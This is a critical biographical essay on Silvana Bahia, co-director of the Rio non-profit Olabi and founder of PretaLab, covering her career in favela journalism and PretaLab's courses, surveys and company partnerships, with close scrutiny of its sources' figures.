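# Silvana Bahia: from communications work in Rio de Janeiro to co-directing Olabi

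## Education and communications work in Rio de Janeiro

Silvana Bahia, who also publishes as Sil Bahia, is a Brazilian journalist who co-directs Olabi, a non-profit in Rio de Janeiro that works to widen access to making technology. She also founded PretaLab, Olabi's initiative for Black women in technology. Her degree was in communication, and she had no technical training when she began working in technology, which she came to through journalism, favela organisations and film. That background helps explain her later arguments. The favela journalists she worked with complained that a few large companies described their neighbourhoods to everyone else, and she later made a similar complaint about software.

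Brazil's national statistics institute, IBGE, asks people to choose their own colour or race from five options: *branca* (white), *preta* (black), *parda* (brown, usually of mixed descent), *amarela* (of East Asian descent) and *indígena*. Researchers and public bodies add the *preta* and *parda* answers together and call the total *negra*, a Portuguese word that English texts translate as Black. Ashoka, an international non-profit that supports social entrepreneurs, uses this definition when it puts Black people at 55.5 per cent of the population, based on IBGE figures for 2022. About a tenth of the population chose *preta* alone. In everyday speech *preta* also means a Black woman, which is where the name PretaLab comes from.

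Bahia learned her trade among the non-profit organisations that exist in many of Rio's favelas, which are self-built, mostly low-income neighbourhoods that the state has historically underserved. These organisations run courses and cultural projects, gather data that official bodies lack, or press governments for services.

Most public information about Bahia's early years comes from a profile that Ashoka published when it elected her a Fellow in 2024. The profile is useful but partial, because Ashoka was explaining its own choice. The biographical part moves from one obstacle to the next until Bahia founds PretaLab, and it omits her master's degree and film work, which fit that story less neatly. Much of the detail, such as her feelings about a colleague in an early job, can only come from Bahia's own recollection years later. The profile gives few dates, and one of them is wrong. It says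 that the Observatório de Favelas, where Bahia worked as a journalist, started in 2006. The organisation gives the year as 2001 in a presentation of its work, and a book marking its twentieth anniversary, Observatório de Favelas (2022), is consistent with that date. The mistake has little effect on the account of Bahia's own life, but a year that appears only in the profile is best read as approximate.

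### University and first jobs

Bahia grew up in the centre of Rio de Janeiro and started work as a teenager to help support her family. According to Ashoka, she was the first in her family to enter university. In an article on Black and Indigenous women in technology, Bahia (2017) wrote that she was the daughter and granddaughter of women who had been domestic workers all their lives, and that it is hard to dream of being something one does not even imagine is possible.

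According to Ashoka, Bahia chose communication because she was interested in people, and she worked to pay her way through a private university where she was one of few Black students. Ashoka does not name the university. *Mídia e Favela* (Ansel and Bahia, 2013), a conference paper on favela media that she wrote with Thiago Ansel, then a doctoral student in communication, lists her degree as a bachelor's in social communication from the Universidade Cândido Mendes in Rio. In Brazil, social communication includes journalism and advertising. The paper names its co-author as Silvana Helena Gomes Bahia, whose first name, surname and employer match hers.

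Ashoka adds that Black people at the time had no incentive to enter university or stay there. The accuracy of this claim depends on when Bahia enrolled, and the profile doesn't give the year. Rio de Janeiro's state university began admitting students under racial quotas in 2003, but a federal law didn't impose them on all federal universities until 2012. A student at a private university in the early 2000s would have had little help of this kind, but the claim would be too sweeping for someone who enrolled a few years later.

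Bahia then applied for internships in communication without success, and someone at the university told her that her curly hair was one of the reasons. Her own recollection is the only source for this remark. In the meantime, she worked as a typist at a domestic and international freight company. She befriended an older colleague there, also a Black woman, and was angry that someone so intelligent was confined to repetitive tasks. According to Ashoka, this colleague's encouragement led Bahia to look for work in her own field again.

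Bahia found work at the Youth Networks Agency (Agência de Redes para Juventude), a Rio organisation that helps young people from favelas turn their own ideas into projects for their neighbourhoods. When her first application went unanswered, she contacted the personnel department, insisted on speaking to the coordinator and introduced herself. The agency then took her on. Ashoka describes the work as social journalism and gives her title as digital culture intern. The title is the earliest sign of a digital element in her career, though it does not indicate technical work. No account survives of what she produced there. She was still at the agency when she joined the Observatório de Favelas.

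### The Observatório de Favelas

The Observatório is a research, communication and advocacy organisation in Maré, a large group of favelas in the north of Rio. According to Ashoka, which had earlier elected the Observatório's co-founder Jailson de Souza to its network, the organisation is based on the idea that anyone who wants to deal with the favelas' problems must first understand them accurately, and that residents' own knowledge is part of that understanding. It works on public security, urban policy, education, communication, and art and culture. Its communication projects include the Escola Popular de Comunicação Crítica, a school where teenagers and young adults from low-income areas learn media concepts and techniques, and a centre that trains photographers from the same areas and helps them find work. In the Observatório's anniversary book, the geographer Henrique Silveira, a member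 of its strategic council, describes its projects as attempts to overcome inequality with favela residents, "especially Black people and women", taking the lead.

Bahia worked there as a journalist. The best evidence of her work is the paper she wrote with Ansel about a project called Mídia e Favela (Media and Favela). For the project, the Observatório looked for media outlets in the favelas and other low-income areas of greater Rio in 2011 and found 104, of which 73 answered a questionnaire. Its researchers also read three Rio newspapers, *O Globo*, *Extra* and *Meia Hora*, every day for six months and collected 640 articles that touched on such areas.

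At least 45 of the 73 outlets had started since 2000, and 39 existed only on the internet. Blogs were the most common type. Forty-eight outlets had never had a sponsor. Of the people who worked on them, 36 of the 91 with technical training in communication earned money from the work, as did 76 of the 415 without it. In the newspapers, Ansel and Bahia found that violence, crime and drugs were the leading theme in each of the six months, at times in more than 70 per cent of the articles. They compared this with an earlier study by Gabriela Nóra and Raquel Paiva, who had found violence or drug trafficking in 314 of the 462 articles on poor communities that *O Globo* ran in its local news section over five months in 2005 and 2006.

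Several people running the outlets told the Observatório that they had started them out of frustration with this coverage. Ocimar Santos, from a website in the Rocinha favela, complained that an internet search for his neighbourhood turned up only crime and violence. He was criticising the news companies, but search technology also contributed to the problem by carrying the newspapers' picture of Rocinha over to the web.

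The part of the paper most relevant to Bahia's later career discusses whether the internet had solved the problem of media concentration. Ansel and Bahia write that a few owners control the mass media, which leaves most people without the means to reach a large audience. The journalist Bernardo Kucinski had argued that the internet had broken the newspapers' monopoly on public speech because new technologies were cheap and did not depend on big capital. As evidence, he pointed out that the three main national papers together sold fewer than 900,000 copies. Ansel and Bahia reply that falling newspaper sales may only mean that audiences have moved from print to audiovisual and interactive media, with the same conglomerates still in place. They also cite the communication scholar Muniz Sodré, who considers the phrase "information revolution" misleading because a revolution would have to change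 who holds power, and the new technologies had tended to keep power where it was.

Ansel and Bahia's own conclusion is closer to Sodré's. They cite an estimate that seven groups controlled 80 per cent of what Brazilians saw, heard and read, and they conclude that new technology does not by itself give everyone the right to communicate. They argue that people also need access to the means of producing messages, and that only public policy can spread this access fairly. The weakness of this argument is that their survey could not test it. The survey counted outlets, staff and sponsors, and its rough figures on web traffic show that three favela sites had more than 100,000 visits a month. It could not show how many of those readers came from outside the favelas, or how many thought differently of them afterwards.

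According to Ashoka, Bahia became interested in technology around 2012, when she saw at the Observatório how it changes the way people communicate and build narratives, and began to question the inequalities in its use and production. The 2013 paper supports the date and about half of the description. It shows her concern with unequal access to media production, but it contains nothing about who writes software or designs devices. The argument may not be hers, since Ansel is the first author and had already written on representations of the favela at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro in 2011. Still, she had put her name to a distinction between using a medium and having the means to produce in it. Four years later she applied the same distinction to technology, writing that democratising access means widening the possibility of creating applications as well as consuming them.

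Ashoka reports that at the Observatório, Bahia came to see her exhaustion and lack of confidence as results of social and racial inequality, and that she believes she became more politically aware there.

### Workshops, film and a master's degree

A biographical note published with Bahia's 2017 article lists her as a former facilitator of the RodAda Hacker marathon, a series of workshops meant to empower women in new technologies. This is her first known work focused on technology itself. It dates from before PretaLab or close to it, but the note does not include exact dates or show whether she taught or only guided groups through their tasks.

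Afroflix is a free online platform for films, series, documentaries and music videos by Black Brazilians. It accepts a work if at least one Black professional appears in the technical or artistic credits. In the conference paper *AFROFLIX* (2018), communication students Santos and Almeida counted about 100 titles on the platform. They explain the need for it with figures from Ancine, the national film agency, on the 142 Brazilian features released in cinemas in 2016. White men directed 75.4 per cent of them, white women 19.7 per cent and Black men 2.1 per cent. No Black woman directed or wrote any of them.

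The newspaper Brasil de Fato names the filmmaker Yasmin Thayná as the founder of Afroflix. Santos and Almeida describe a group, nearly all women, that formed around the idea: Thayná, "the journalist Silvana Bahia", the developer and interface designer Steffania Paola, a graphic designer and two researcher-producers, with help from another communicator. The two accounts are compatible if Thayná had the idea and the others helped to build it. Bahia's share of the work is unclear, but judging by this list, she helped to make the digital platform as a journalist while someone else wrote the code.

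She also has a master's degree in Culture and Territorialities from the Universidade Federal Fluminense, a public university in Niterói, across the bay from Rio. The degree appears in the biographical note to her 2017 article and on a 2020 speaker's page from Enap, Brazil's National School of Public Administration. Neither gives the title of her dissertation or the year she finished. She very probably completed the degree between 2013, when a paper listed her with only a bachelor's degree, and March 2017, when the article came out. The dissertation would be useful evidence of her thinking as she moved from media to technology, but its subject is unknown.

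Ashoka is the only source for Bahia's articles for the BBC, and it doesn't give their titles, their dates or the name of the BBC service that ran them. According to Ashoka, Bahia wrote the articles and talked with a number of grassroots leaders before Gabriela Agustini invited her to work at Olabi.

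## Joining Olabi and founding PretaLab

Olabi was about two years old when its founder, Gabriela Agustini, invited Bahia to work there. It had started in Rio in 2014 as a makerspace, a shared workshop where people use tools they do not own and learn from one another. Bahia later told Brasil de Fato that the aim was to widen access to digital fabrication, the making of objects with computer-controlled machines such as 3D printers and laser cutters. The thinking was that innovation belongs to whoever has the ideas, not only to the big research centres. re:publica's *Gabriela Agustini*, a speaker's biography for a 2015 conference in Berlin, describes Olabi as an "entrepreneurship hub" for sharing knowledge and developing tools "from carpentry to robotics".

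Agustini, like Bahia, came from communications. According to Ashoka's *Gabriela Agustini* (2023), the profile that accompanied her own election as a Fellow, she studied social communication at the University of São Paulo (USP) and worked for six years as a journalist in the digital departments of media groups. From 2009 to 2011 she was community manager of CulturaDigital.Br, the Ministry of Culture's online network for digital culture. As a journalist, she had come to believe that technology is a kind of language that people must learn to understand how it works, so she had good reason to hire Bahia, a journalist with no technical degree.

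Olabi was still a business at the time. A Ford Foundation grant record lists it as *Olabi Inovação e Tecnologia Ltda ME*, the name of a small limited company, and according to Ashoka it officially became a social organisation only in 2017. The foundation, a large American philanthropy, approved $200,000 in November 2015 for Olabi to develop ways of setting up and maintaining community laboratories that would draw more young Afro-Brazilians into "technocultural production". In the same year, Olabi and the Observatório de Favelas ran Gambiarra Favela Tech (a *gambiarra* is an improvised fix), a programme in which young people from Maré worked with electronic circuits. Olabi was therefore already working with Black and favela youth before Bahia arrived, and her contribution was the focus on Black women.

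Gambiarra Favela Tech may also have brought Bahia and Agustini into contact, since Bahia had worked at the Observatório. Another possible link is the Universidade Cândido Mendes, where Bahia took her degree and where Agustini was teaching by 2016, according to re:publica's *Gabriela Agustini* (2016). Both links are guesses, since Ashoka does not explain how the two met. The date Bahia joined Olabi is more certain, because she wrote in March 2017 that she had started there a year earlier, which would be about early 2016.

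### From a hub to a survey

In *Mulheres Negras e Tecnologia*, Rensi and Bahia (2017) report on a panel they organised that November at the Internet Forum in Brazil. Bahia told the audience that she had never seen herself as a woman of technology and had learned about programming at the RodAda Hacker workshops. After joining Olabi, she committed to bringing in other women whom the field excluded.

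Bahia first planned a hub where Black women would exchange technology skills, but the team knew too few people to start one. She told Brasil de Fato in 2018 that they already had the idea in 2016 but knew no more than ten Black women in Rio who worked in technology or innovation, "considering the limits of our bubble". In the panel report, she recalls knowing nobody in the field, but that report is a rapporteur's summary and may have shortened what she said.

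The team knew ten Black women in the field, which could mean that there were very few or just that the team hadn't met the others. They found plenty of published research on women in technology, but it seldom separated the women by race. They therefore changed strategy and set out to find the women first, by collecting data and personal stories. When PretaLab opened, Bahia still listed a network of collaboration, which was part of the earlier plan, among its aims.

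PretaLab officially began on 17 March 2017, after Olabi had spent a year holding meetings and activities and raising the subject with other organisations. It was aimed at Black and Indigenous women. It mainly used a simple form on its website, where women described their experience and what they wanted to learn and do. The project also included a video campaign in which ten women would tell their stories. Bahia talked about this campaign at the November panel, and in the 2018 interview she said that the team was still making the ten videos, so the series was probably not ready at the launch. By November the team had identified 40 independent technology projects around Brazil, and it planned to publish its data in December.

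Bahia credited the Ford Foundation with supporting the initiative. The foundation's November 2015 grant ran until April 2017, a few weeks past the launch, but the grant record does not mention PretaLab. The money may have come from that grant, whose purpose was close enough to cover PretaLab, or from a separate one.

Accounts also differ on who created PretaLab. Ashoka's profile of Bahia presents it as her creation and her response to obstacles she had faced. The profile of Agustini has two versions, one in which Agustini created a community of Black women in technology "in partnership with Silvana Bahia", and another in which Bahia created PretaLab as a programme at Olabi. Bahia usually wrote "we" when describing the decisions. But she was in charge of PretaLab from the start, and it is fair to call her its founder, though Olabi already had the premises, the funder and an interest in Black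 youth.

### The founding essay

Ten days after the launch, Bahia published an essay on the feminist blog #AgoraÉQueSãoElas to explain PretaLab and ask readers to share the form. She begins with a talk by the rapper Preta Rara about having been a domestic worker. Bahia writes that she comes from a family of domestic workers and "defied the statistics" by not becoming one, and she uses this history to introduce her argument about role models. She put it more bluntly a year later, telling Brasil de Fato that technology jobs usually go to the bosses' sons and daughters, while domestic work is an almost certain destiny for Black and Indigenous women.

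She goes on to argue that important decisions increasingly depend on digital technology, and that people who stay outside it lose the power to intervene. She writes that technology has so far tended to concentrate income and opportunity, so all kinds of people should produce it. She had followed a growing discussion about bringing more women into the field, but felt that race was missing from it.

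She tentatively suggests two causes for the absence of Black and Indigenous women. The first is access, since almost everything in the field is expensive and in English, and few public or private policies help these women enter or stay. The second is a lack of role models. PretaLab's two activities correspond roughly to these causes. The videos would provide role models, and the data would support demands for policies on access, which she says are hard to direct without data.

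Bahia wanted to know how many Black women worked in technology in Brazil, but none of the figures she had gave that number. Women made up 15.53 per cent of students entering computing and technology courses in Brazil, according to education ministry data from 2013. A study that she attributes to the *Harvard Business Review* found that 41 per cent of women working in technology eventually left, against 17 per cent of men. Neither figure separates women by race. Black women were 4 per cent of the women who had founded technology start-ups in the United States. CNPq, the national research council, included no Black women in its list of pioneers of Brazilian science. None of the figures covers Indigenous women. Bahia acknowledges these gaps in the essay, and they support her case for a survey.

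Bahia writes that in 120 years USP had not graduated even ten Black women, and she attributes the count to Poligen, a gender research group at its engineering school. This cannot be true of the whole university, which opened only in 1934 and has faculties of law, medicine and education. The count covers only the engineering school, the Escola Politécnica, which dates from 1893 and joined USP later, though it is still a striking figure for a leading engineering school. At the panel in November 2017, the moderator made the same mistake, telling the audience that USP had graduated seven Black women in 121 years and crediting the data to PretaLab. Bahia gave the correct version to Brasil de Fato in 2018.

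The two causes are plausible, but the essay contains little evidence for either, and Bahia still called them "a theory" in 2018. They also leave out what employers do. Rensi and Bahia report that at the November panel Maria Eloisa, a design researcher taking part in PretaLab at Bahia's invitation, said that companies rarely choose a Black woman over white candidates, whatever her CV. The figure of 41 per cent also suggests that employers play a part, since those women had entered the field and then left it. Bahia calls for policies that help women to stay, which would address part of this problem, but she does not name discrimination in hiring as a cause.

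At the same panel, Marielle Franco, a Rio city councillor who had grown up in Maré, asked how Black women could move beyond representation, which she considered symbolic, and compete for public money for health, transport and housing. Gunmen murdered her four months later. Her question applies especially to the videos, since role models may change what a girl hopes for but not her school's budget. Bahia would presumably have answered by pointing to the data, which she wanted to use to influence public policy.

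### Who counts as working in technology

In the essay's call, Bahia invited software developers, computer and data scientists and engineers, as well as content producers, social media analysts, internet activists, garage inventors, digital artists and the many women who had taught themselves electronics, robotics or software from YouTube tutorials. At the November panel, she said that technology is not only digital. She counted playing a drum and embroidery as technology, and said that embroidery can be combined with 3D printing.

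Others in Rio were making similar arguments. *Favelados 2.0*, Pio's article on maker culture in the favelas, quotes Thamyra Thâmara, who conceived the favela media project GatoMÍDIA. Thâmara considers it elitist to reserve the word "maker" for people who program or develop apps. To her, a man who extends an internet cable and shares the connection with his whole street is also a maker.

A wide definition had practical advantages for PretaLab. If access to courses and jobs is unequal, a survey that accepts only graduates and employees will miss many of the women kept out, including some with real skills. A wide definition also gives women who would not call themselves technologists a reason to answer. Bahia had been one of these women, and a narrow definition would have excluded her.

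Bahia wrote that "we know we are few" but that it was important to know how few. An open form cannot show how many such women there are, because it reaches people through friends and hashtags, and nobody knows how many eligible women never saw it. The wide definition makes the problem worse, because there is no official total of garage inventors or self-taught experimenters to compare the answers with. PretaLab's numbers also cannot be compared with figures for computing students or employees of technology firms, which count a much smaller group.

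PretaLab inspired a study by Barros, Fonseca and Uali, who describe PretaLab as a general mapping. They limited their own work to Afro-Brazilian and African women who teach and do research on digital technologies at public universities. A researcher can, at least in principle, list everyone in that group, but it leaves out the self-taught women Bahia wanted to reach.

The definition also fits poorly with her own distinction between creating applications and consuming them. A social media analyst may be highly skilled and still work entirely on platforms that other people have built. If the survey counts her together with a software developer, a high total could hide the shortage that PretaLab set out to expose. Separate totals for each kind of work would avoid this. But PretaLab began as a campaign to find women and put them in touch with one another, and the wide definition was the better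 choice for that purpose. *Um manifesto* (Jorge Júnior, 2024) describes how PretaLab later became a permanent programme that included courses and work with companies.

### Her titles and the shared directorship

Bahia appears as Olabi's programme director (*diretora de programas*) in the biographical note to her March 2017 essay and in the report of the November panel. In 2018 Brasil de Fato called her project director (*diretora de projetos*), as did RioOnWatch's *'Black Women Shaping the Future'*, an account of a discussion held that June at Olabi's space in the Botafogo district. Nothing suggests that the change of title was a promotion.

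By 2020 her position had changed to co-executive director of Olabi and coordinator of PretaLab, according to *Silvana Bahia*, Enap's speaker page from that year. In *Carta de Manifestação de Interesse*, Bahia (2020) wrote to Brazil's Internet Steering Committee as Olabi's legal representative to express the organisation's interest in taking part in the committee's elections. She described Olabi as having activities in at least six Brazilian states and eight other countries. In 2023 she signed another such letter as co-executive director. *Digital Autonomy and Knowledge Production by Black Brazilian Women* (Arriaga and Villar, 2021) calls her only the director of Olabi, which is too imprecise to help date the change.

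The sources differ on when the shared directorship began. According to Ashoka, Agustini and Bahia have managed Olabi together since 2017, but Bahia was still using the title of programme director in November 2017 and appeared as project director in June 2018. Most likely, the two women were already running Olabi together in practice before Bahia's title changed to reflect it, sometime between mid-2018 and 2020. Ashoka may also have been referring to Olabi's change of legal form, which it dates to 2017 as well. If Bahia became an officer of the new organisation then, its founding papers would show it.

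Bahia is responsible for PretaLab. According to her profile, Agustini is responsible for much of Olabi's other work, including technology workshops for children and a platform where people over 60 learn digital skills by teaching online workshops. Agustini also curates events and presents a television programme about makers. Her re:publica (2024) biography gives her title as "founder and executive director", without the "co-", years after Bahia began using the shared title. The two women together train and advise companies that want to hire and keep more Black staff, and they have produced e-books on the subject.

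## What PretaLab does and what its figures show

PretaLab now teaches Black women to program, connects them with each other and with employers, advises companies on hiring, and publishes data on race and gender in technology. Most figures on its results come from Ashoka's 2024 profile of Bahia. They cover the number of women it has taught, the members of its network and the Black staff of one partner company, but not the number of women who found a technology job because of PretaLab.

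### Courses and the network

In 2018 Brasil de Fato mentioned WordPretas, a workshop PretaLab ran with Minas Programam, a group that teaches programming to women. PretaLab's longer training cycles started the same year. According to Ashoka, a cycle lasts two to three months, with seven hours of lessons a week, and takes about 70 students in two classes. That is 60 to 90 hours in total, enough to introduce a beginner to programming but not to train a developer.

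The cycles are for Black and Indigenous women who are new to technology. The teachers are Black professionals who work in the industry, which fits the emphasis on role models in Bahia's 2017 essay. Students learn a programming language and practise teaching themselves new material and solving unexpected problems. Women in the network can also talk to Black psychologists about racism at work, burnout and trouble fitting in with colleagues.

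Bahia developed PretaLab's education pillar with Michelle Borges Miranda, known as Biamichelle, a Black researcher and activist from the northern state of Pará. They met in 2017 and began this joint work in 2020. Bahia's tribute to her appears in *TIC, Governança da Internet, Gênero, Raça e Diversidade* (Barbosa, Tresca and Lauschner, 2023), a collection from Brazil's Internet Steering Committee. Miranda was taking a doctorate in computer science, with a focus on managing diversity, and brought technical training that Bahia lacked. She died in November 2022, aged 35. The cycles had started two years before the joint work, and it is unclear how much of their present form is hers. Ashoka credits the training programme to Bahia and does not mention Miranda.

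At a seminar in March 2022, Miranda said that people often asked her what to do about the lack of diversity in computing. Her answer was to try everything possible and see what worked best. To know what works best, PretaLab would have to track what happens to its students, and its public figures do not cover that.

Ashoka reports that around 900 women have studied with PretaLab since it began. At 70 students a cycle, that would be about 13 cycles, or roughly two a year from 2018 to 2024, which is plausible for a small organisation. This is only a rough check, because cycles vary in size and the total may include women who attended the early workshops. One cycle, "O Poder do Futuro" (The Power of the Future), had 100 places. Disney supported it as part of the launch of the film *Black Panther: Wakanda Forever*, according to the company's *PretaLab lança bolsas de estudos para jovens negras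 e indígenas*.

A woman who "has studied" with PretaLab may have finished a course or only enrolled in one. If a quarter dropped out, for example, about 675 of the 900 would have finished. The Disney figure is weaker still, since it is the number of places on offer before anyone had enrolled.

There is also no figure for jobs gained. Ashoka points out that women in the network work at companies such as Google and the technology consultancy Thoughtworks. But the network's teachers and mentors include senior employees of these companies who already had their careers before they came to PretaLab. A fair test would compare the jobs of women who took a course with those of similar applicants who didn't get a place, a year or two later.

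The network had more than 1,300 members by 2024. It includes former students but is open to any Black woman involved in technology, so about 400 members must have joined without taking a course. That suggests the network is useful to women who already have the skills, though the total does not separate active members from those who only signed up. Ashoka says women from PretaLab also help to drive two other projects, Minas Programam and Reprograma, which together reach more than 50,000 people. PretaLab's own results should not include those people, because they are not its students. The latest available totals are from 2024, so PretaLab's growth in 2025 and 2026 is unknown.

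### The surveys

PretaLab's first research was the 2017 mapping. The only total in Rensi and Bahia's report is 40 technology projects, which doesn't show how many women were involved, since a project may involve one person or twenty. In 2018, after the data were due, Bahia still described the mapping to Brasil de Fato as one of PretaLab's two current aims. She said that without data it was difficult even to say that such women existed. The open form could help show that they did, although it could not measure their share of the sector.

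Researchers could already work out basic figures from the census, although Ashoka calls the data from this early work "previously non-existent". That may be true of the women's own accounts. *Mulheres negras no campo das tecnologias de informação* (Vieira, 2021), an undergraduate research project at the State University of Campinas, cites a 2017 paper by Tatiele Pereira de Souza that draws on the censuses from 1980 to 2010. In De Souza's table, white men are 61.7 per cent of the information technology group, white women 16.9 per cent and Black women 4.4 per cent. The figure for Black women is close to the statistic Bahia was looking for when she launched the mapping.

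In 2019 PretaLab and Thoughtworks produced #QuemCodaBR ("Who codes BR"), a survey of people working in technology. According to Brasil de Fato, the survey found that women made up less than 20 per cent of teams and that one respondent in three had no Black colleague on their team. Vieira cites other figures from the survey: 68 per cent men and 31.5 per cent women, 58.3 per cent white and 36.9 per cent Black. These percentages probably describe the survey's respondents, though Vieira presents them as describing technology professionals in general.

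If women were 31.5 per cent of the profession, it would be odd for them to make up less than 20 per cent of teams. The two figures would be consistent if women were keener than men to answer the survey, which is easy to imagine when one of the organisers is a group for Black women.

The same may be true of race. If 36.9 per cent of technology workers were Black and they were spread evenly across teams, someone with five colleagues would have about a one in ten chance of having no Black colleague (0.631 to the power of five), but a third of the respondents had none. Unless most teams were very small, either Black workers were concentrated in some teams or the survey overrepresented them.

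Neither Brasil de Fato nor Vieira gives the number of respondents to #QuemCodaBR or explains how the organisers recruited them, so the survey is not a safe source for national percentages. It is still good evidence that many of the people it reached worked in teams without Black members.

PretaLab's best-known figures come from a report it released in March 2022. According to the report, Black women are nearly 30 per cent of Brazil's population but hold only 11 per cent of the jobs in the technology sector. PretaLab compiled the report from existing sources, which according to Jorge Júnior were IBGE's household survey for 2018, the Higher Education Census for 2019 and data from Brasscom, the trade association of Brazil's information and communication technology companies. The population figure is about 28 per cent and covers *preta* and *parda* women together, although Brasil de Fato used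 only the word *pretas*.

The 11 per cent figure comes from Brasscom's *Diversidades no Setor TIC* (2021), which draws on official employment records. This is therefore the only one of PretaLab's three pieces of research whose figures can describe the whole sector, apart from freelancers and others without a formal job. Jorge Júnior calls the source a survey of 845,000 professionals, but that number was Brasscom's total for everyone employed in the sector in 2018.

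Brasscom's 11 per cent covers everyone who works for an ICT company, not only technical staff, and it includes Indigenous women. Women held 23.9 per cent of technical jobs and were better represented in administration, call centres and human resources. Among women in the sector whose race was on record, about a third were Black, brown or Indigenous. If the same was true in technical jobs, these women would have held about 8 per cent of them. This is a rough estimate, and De Souza's 4.4 per cent suggests that the true share could be lower.

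Brasscom lists 59 per cent of the workforce as white or Asian and 30 per cent as Black, brown or Indigenous. The remaining 11 per cent have no race on record. Even if every woman in that group were Black, Black women's share of the workforce would rise only from 11 to about 15 per cent, still far below 28.

Comparing the ICT sector with the whole population also exaggerates how far it lags behind the rest of the labour market. In 2018 women were 51 per cent of the population, 44 per cent of all formal employees and 37 per cent of the ICT workforce, so half of the gap between their shares of the population and of the ICT workforce was present across formal employment. It would be better to compare Black women's share of the ICT workforce with their share of all formal jobs.

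Writers sometimes quote the 11 per cent figure alongside figures that measure something else. *Reprogramando o problema da diversidade na tecnologia*, an Inter-American Development Bank blog article, reports that women hold 20 per cent of technology jobs and Black women 11 per cent. Black women would then be more than half of the women in the sector, compared with about a third in Brasscom's records. The 20 per cent figure is probably based on a narrower definition of a technology job.

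PretaLab's report also has figures on education. The 3 per cent figure that Jorge Júnior gives for computer engineering must be Black women's share of the students. He writes that only 3 per cent of Black women are enrolled in the subject, which would be about 1.7 million people. The report also makes a business case, that profits are more likely where executives are more diverse. This is weak support for hiring more Black women, because successful companies may find it easier to recruit widely. PretaLab's main argument, that excluding Black women is unjust, does not depend on the business case.

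The later data do not settle whether Black women's share of the sector has risen since PretaLab started. Brasscom's *Relatório de Diversidade no Setor TIC* (2024) puts women at 39 per cent of the workforce in 2021, two percentage points more than in 2018. It also warns that the employees with no declared race may compromise any analysis of racial inequality.

### Companies and political candidates

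Bahia wrote little about what employers do in her 2017 essay. In 2022, when she and Agustini had been working with companies for several years, she told Brasil de Fato that companies had to change internally and create a healthy environment for the people they hired.

In 2018 they held a recruitment drive with Thoughtworks in Salvador, a mostly Black city in the north-east, called Enegrecer Recrutamento Expresso (*enegrecer* means to make Black). It was Thoughtworks' first selection process only for Black candidates. The company later created a Portuguese-language training programme for new Black employees. According to Ashoka, the Black share of its staff rose from 15 to 38 per cent, "with 25% in leadership positions". This could mean that a quarter of the leaders were Black or that a quarter of the Black employees were leaders.

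One recruitment drive is unlikely to explain such a rise. A company with 100 employees, 15 of them Black, would have to hire another 37 Black people and nobody else to reach 38 per cent. If only half of its new employees were Black, it would have to hire about 190 people. Thoughtworks must have changed its hiring over a longer period, and its own managers and recruiters deserve much of the credit.

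PretaLab probably contributed to the rise at Thoughtworks, but nobody can say how much. Ashoka gives no dates for the two percentages and no figures for similar companies that did not work with PretaLab. Other employers may have been hiring more Black staff in the same years, and employees may have become more willing to declare themselves Black. Thoughtworks also chose to work with PretaLab, which suggests that its managers already wanted change. The figures include men, so they do not show how many more Black women the company employed. Thoughtworks' *Enegrecer as narrativas*, a guide based on an event about Black voices in journalism, confirms that PretaLab was a partner and Bahia a speaker, but it is not evidence about hiring.

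As a result of a partnership with PretaLab, Google switched its selection process for technology interns from English to Portuguese and helped those it hired to improve their English. This removed one of the barriers that Bahia had named in 2017. In support of the change, Ashoka claims that 5 per cent of Brazilians speak English and that only 1 per cent of those speak it fluently. That would mean one Brazilian in 2,000 is fluent, which is hard to believe. The 1 per cent was probably meant as a share of the whole population. Either way, an English-language process shuts out most applicants. Google could show the effect of the switch by publishing the number of Black interns it hired before and after.

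Olabi also gave inclusive leadership training to Google's leading engineers in Latin America and to managers of new staff. For the online marketplace OLX, Bahia helped design an internship programme for cis and trans women, and advised the interns on diversity and inclusion. The programme was not only for Black women. Companies can also advertise jobs for Black women on PretaLab's website, but there is no count of the women hired this way.

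Company policies do not guarantee better treatment. In Vieira's survey of women in technology, 57.5 per cent said that their employer had measures to promote diversity or prevent discrimination, yet 45 per cent had suffered discrimination at work. Her percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 40 women, 16 of them Black, so the results may not be typical. They are still a reason to judge PretaLab's company training by what Black employees experience afterwards. Ashoka describes managers as surprised and eager to change once they learn more about inclusion, but their reactions are much weaker evidence that the training works.

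According to Ashoka's profile, PretaLab also hosted the Black Women Decide movement, which collects data on the under-representation of Black women in politics, encourages them to run for office and supports those who win. It ran a national campaign for votes for Black women and financed the campaigns of 27 candidates for deputy, one in each state. This is the closest PretaLab has come to answering Marielle Franco's question about how to move from representation to power over public money. But the profile does not specify the election or the sums, or name any candidate who won. Ashoka also says that government has used PretaLab's data to argue for programmes and indicators for Black women, but does not name one that resulted.

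### Academic studies and participants' accounts

Jorge Júnior's 2024 conference paper examines the 2022 report and PretaLab's video manifesto, which Olabi posted on YouTube in September 2021. The video invites Black women to join together and move into technology, using the image of a link that opens new paths. He reads it through the theory of technological appropriation, in which people adopt technologies and adapt them for their own purposes rather than just using them passively. He concludes that the work of Olabi and PretaLab fits this theory.

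The paper is a useful account of PretaLab's aims, but it does not test the results, because Jorge Júnior studied what PretaLab published and did not interview its students. His findings include the claims that Brazil remains hostage to biased technologies and wastes opportunities by keeping Black women out of innovation. PretaLab's own report makes both claims in almost the same words, in a passage that Brasil de Fato quoted in 2022, so they do not independently support PretaLab's case.

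In *Tecnologia é sobre pessoas*, a conference paper based on her master's dissertation, Xavier (2025) interviewed women who had taken PretaLab's introductory cycle and participants in a course run by the Instituto da Hora, another Rio organisation concerned with racism and technology. She looked for themes that recurred in the interviews.

One theme was that education had changed the participants' lives. The other was what Xavier calls "modern *aquilombamento*", after the *quilombos*, communities founded by people who had escaped slavery. The Black women she interviewed felt part of a community that understood and strengthened them. They also described racism and sexism in everyday life and in technology. The women valued the company of others like them, which supports PretaLab's decision to combine programming classes with a network and counselling.

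Xavier reports the two courses together, although their students differed. The Instituto da Hora's course was for young people from the outskirts of Belém and Recife, so some findings may reflect one course more than the other. Women who agree to an interview may also be those who liked their course most. Her study is the best outside evidence of how students experience PretaLab, but she did not set out to measure how many finished the course or found work.

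Isabelle Lemos, an innovation analyst at one of Brazil's main technology parks, told Brasil de Fato that stereotypes about who belongs in technology had at first kept her from considering a career in it. She found PretaLab while looking for role models, and was impressed by its argument that women who stay out of innovation lose the power to intervene in the world. Her story fits Bahia's theory about role models, though Lemos was already looking for them when she found PretaLab.

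## Recognition, present roles and public views on technology

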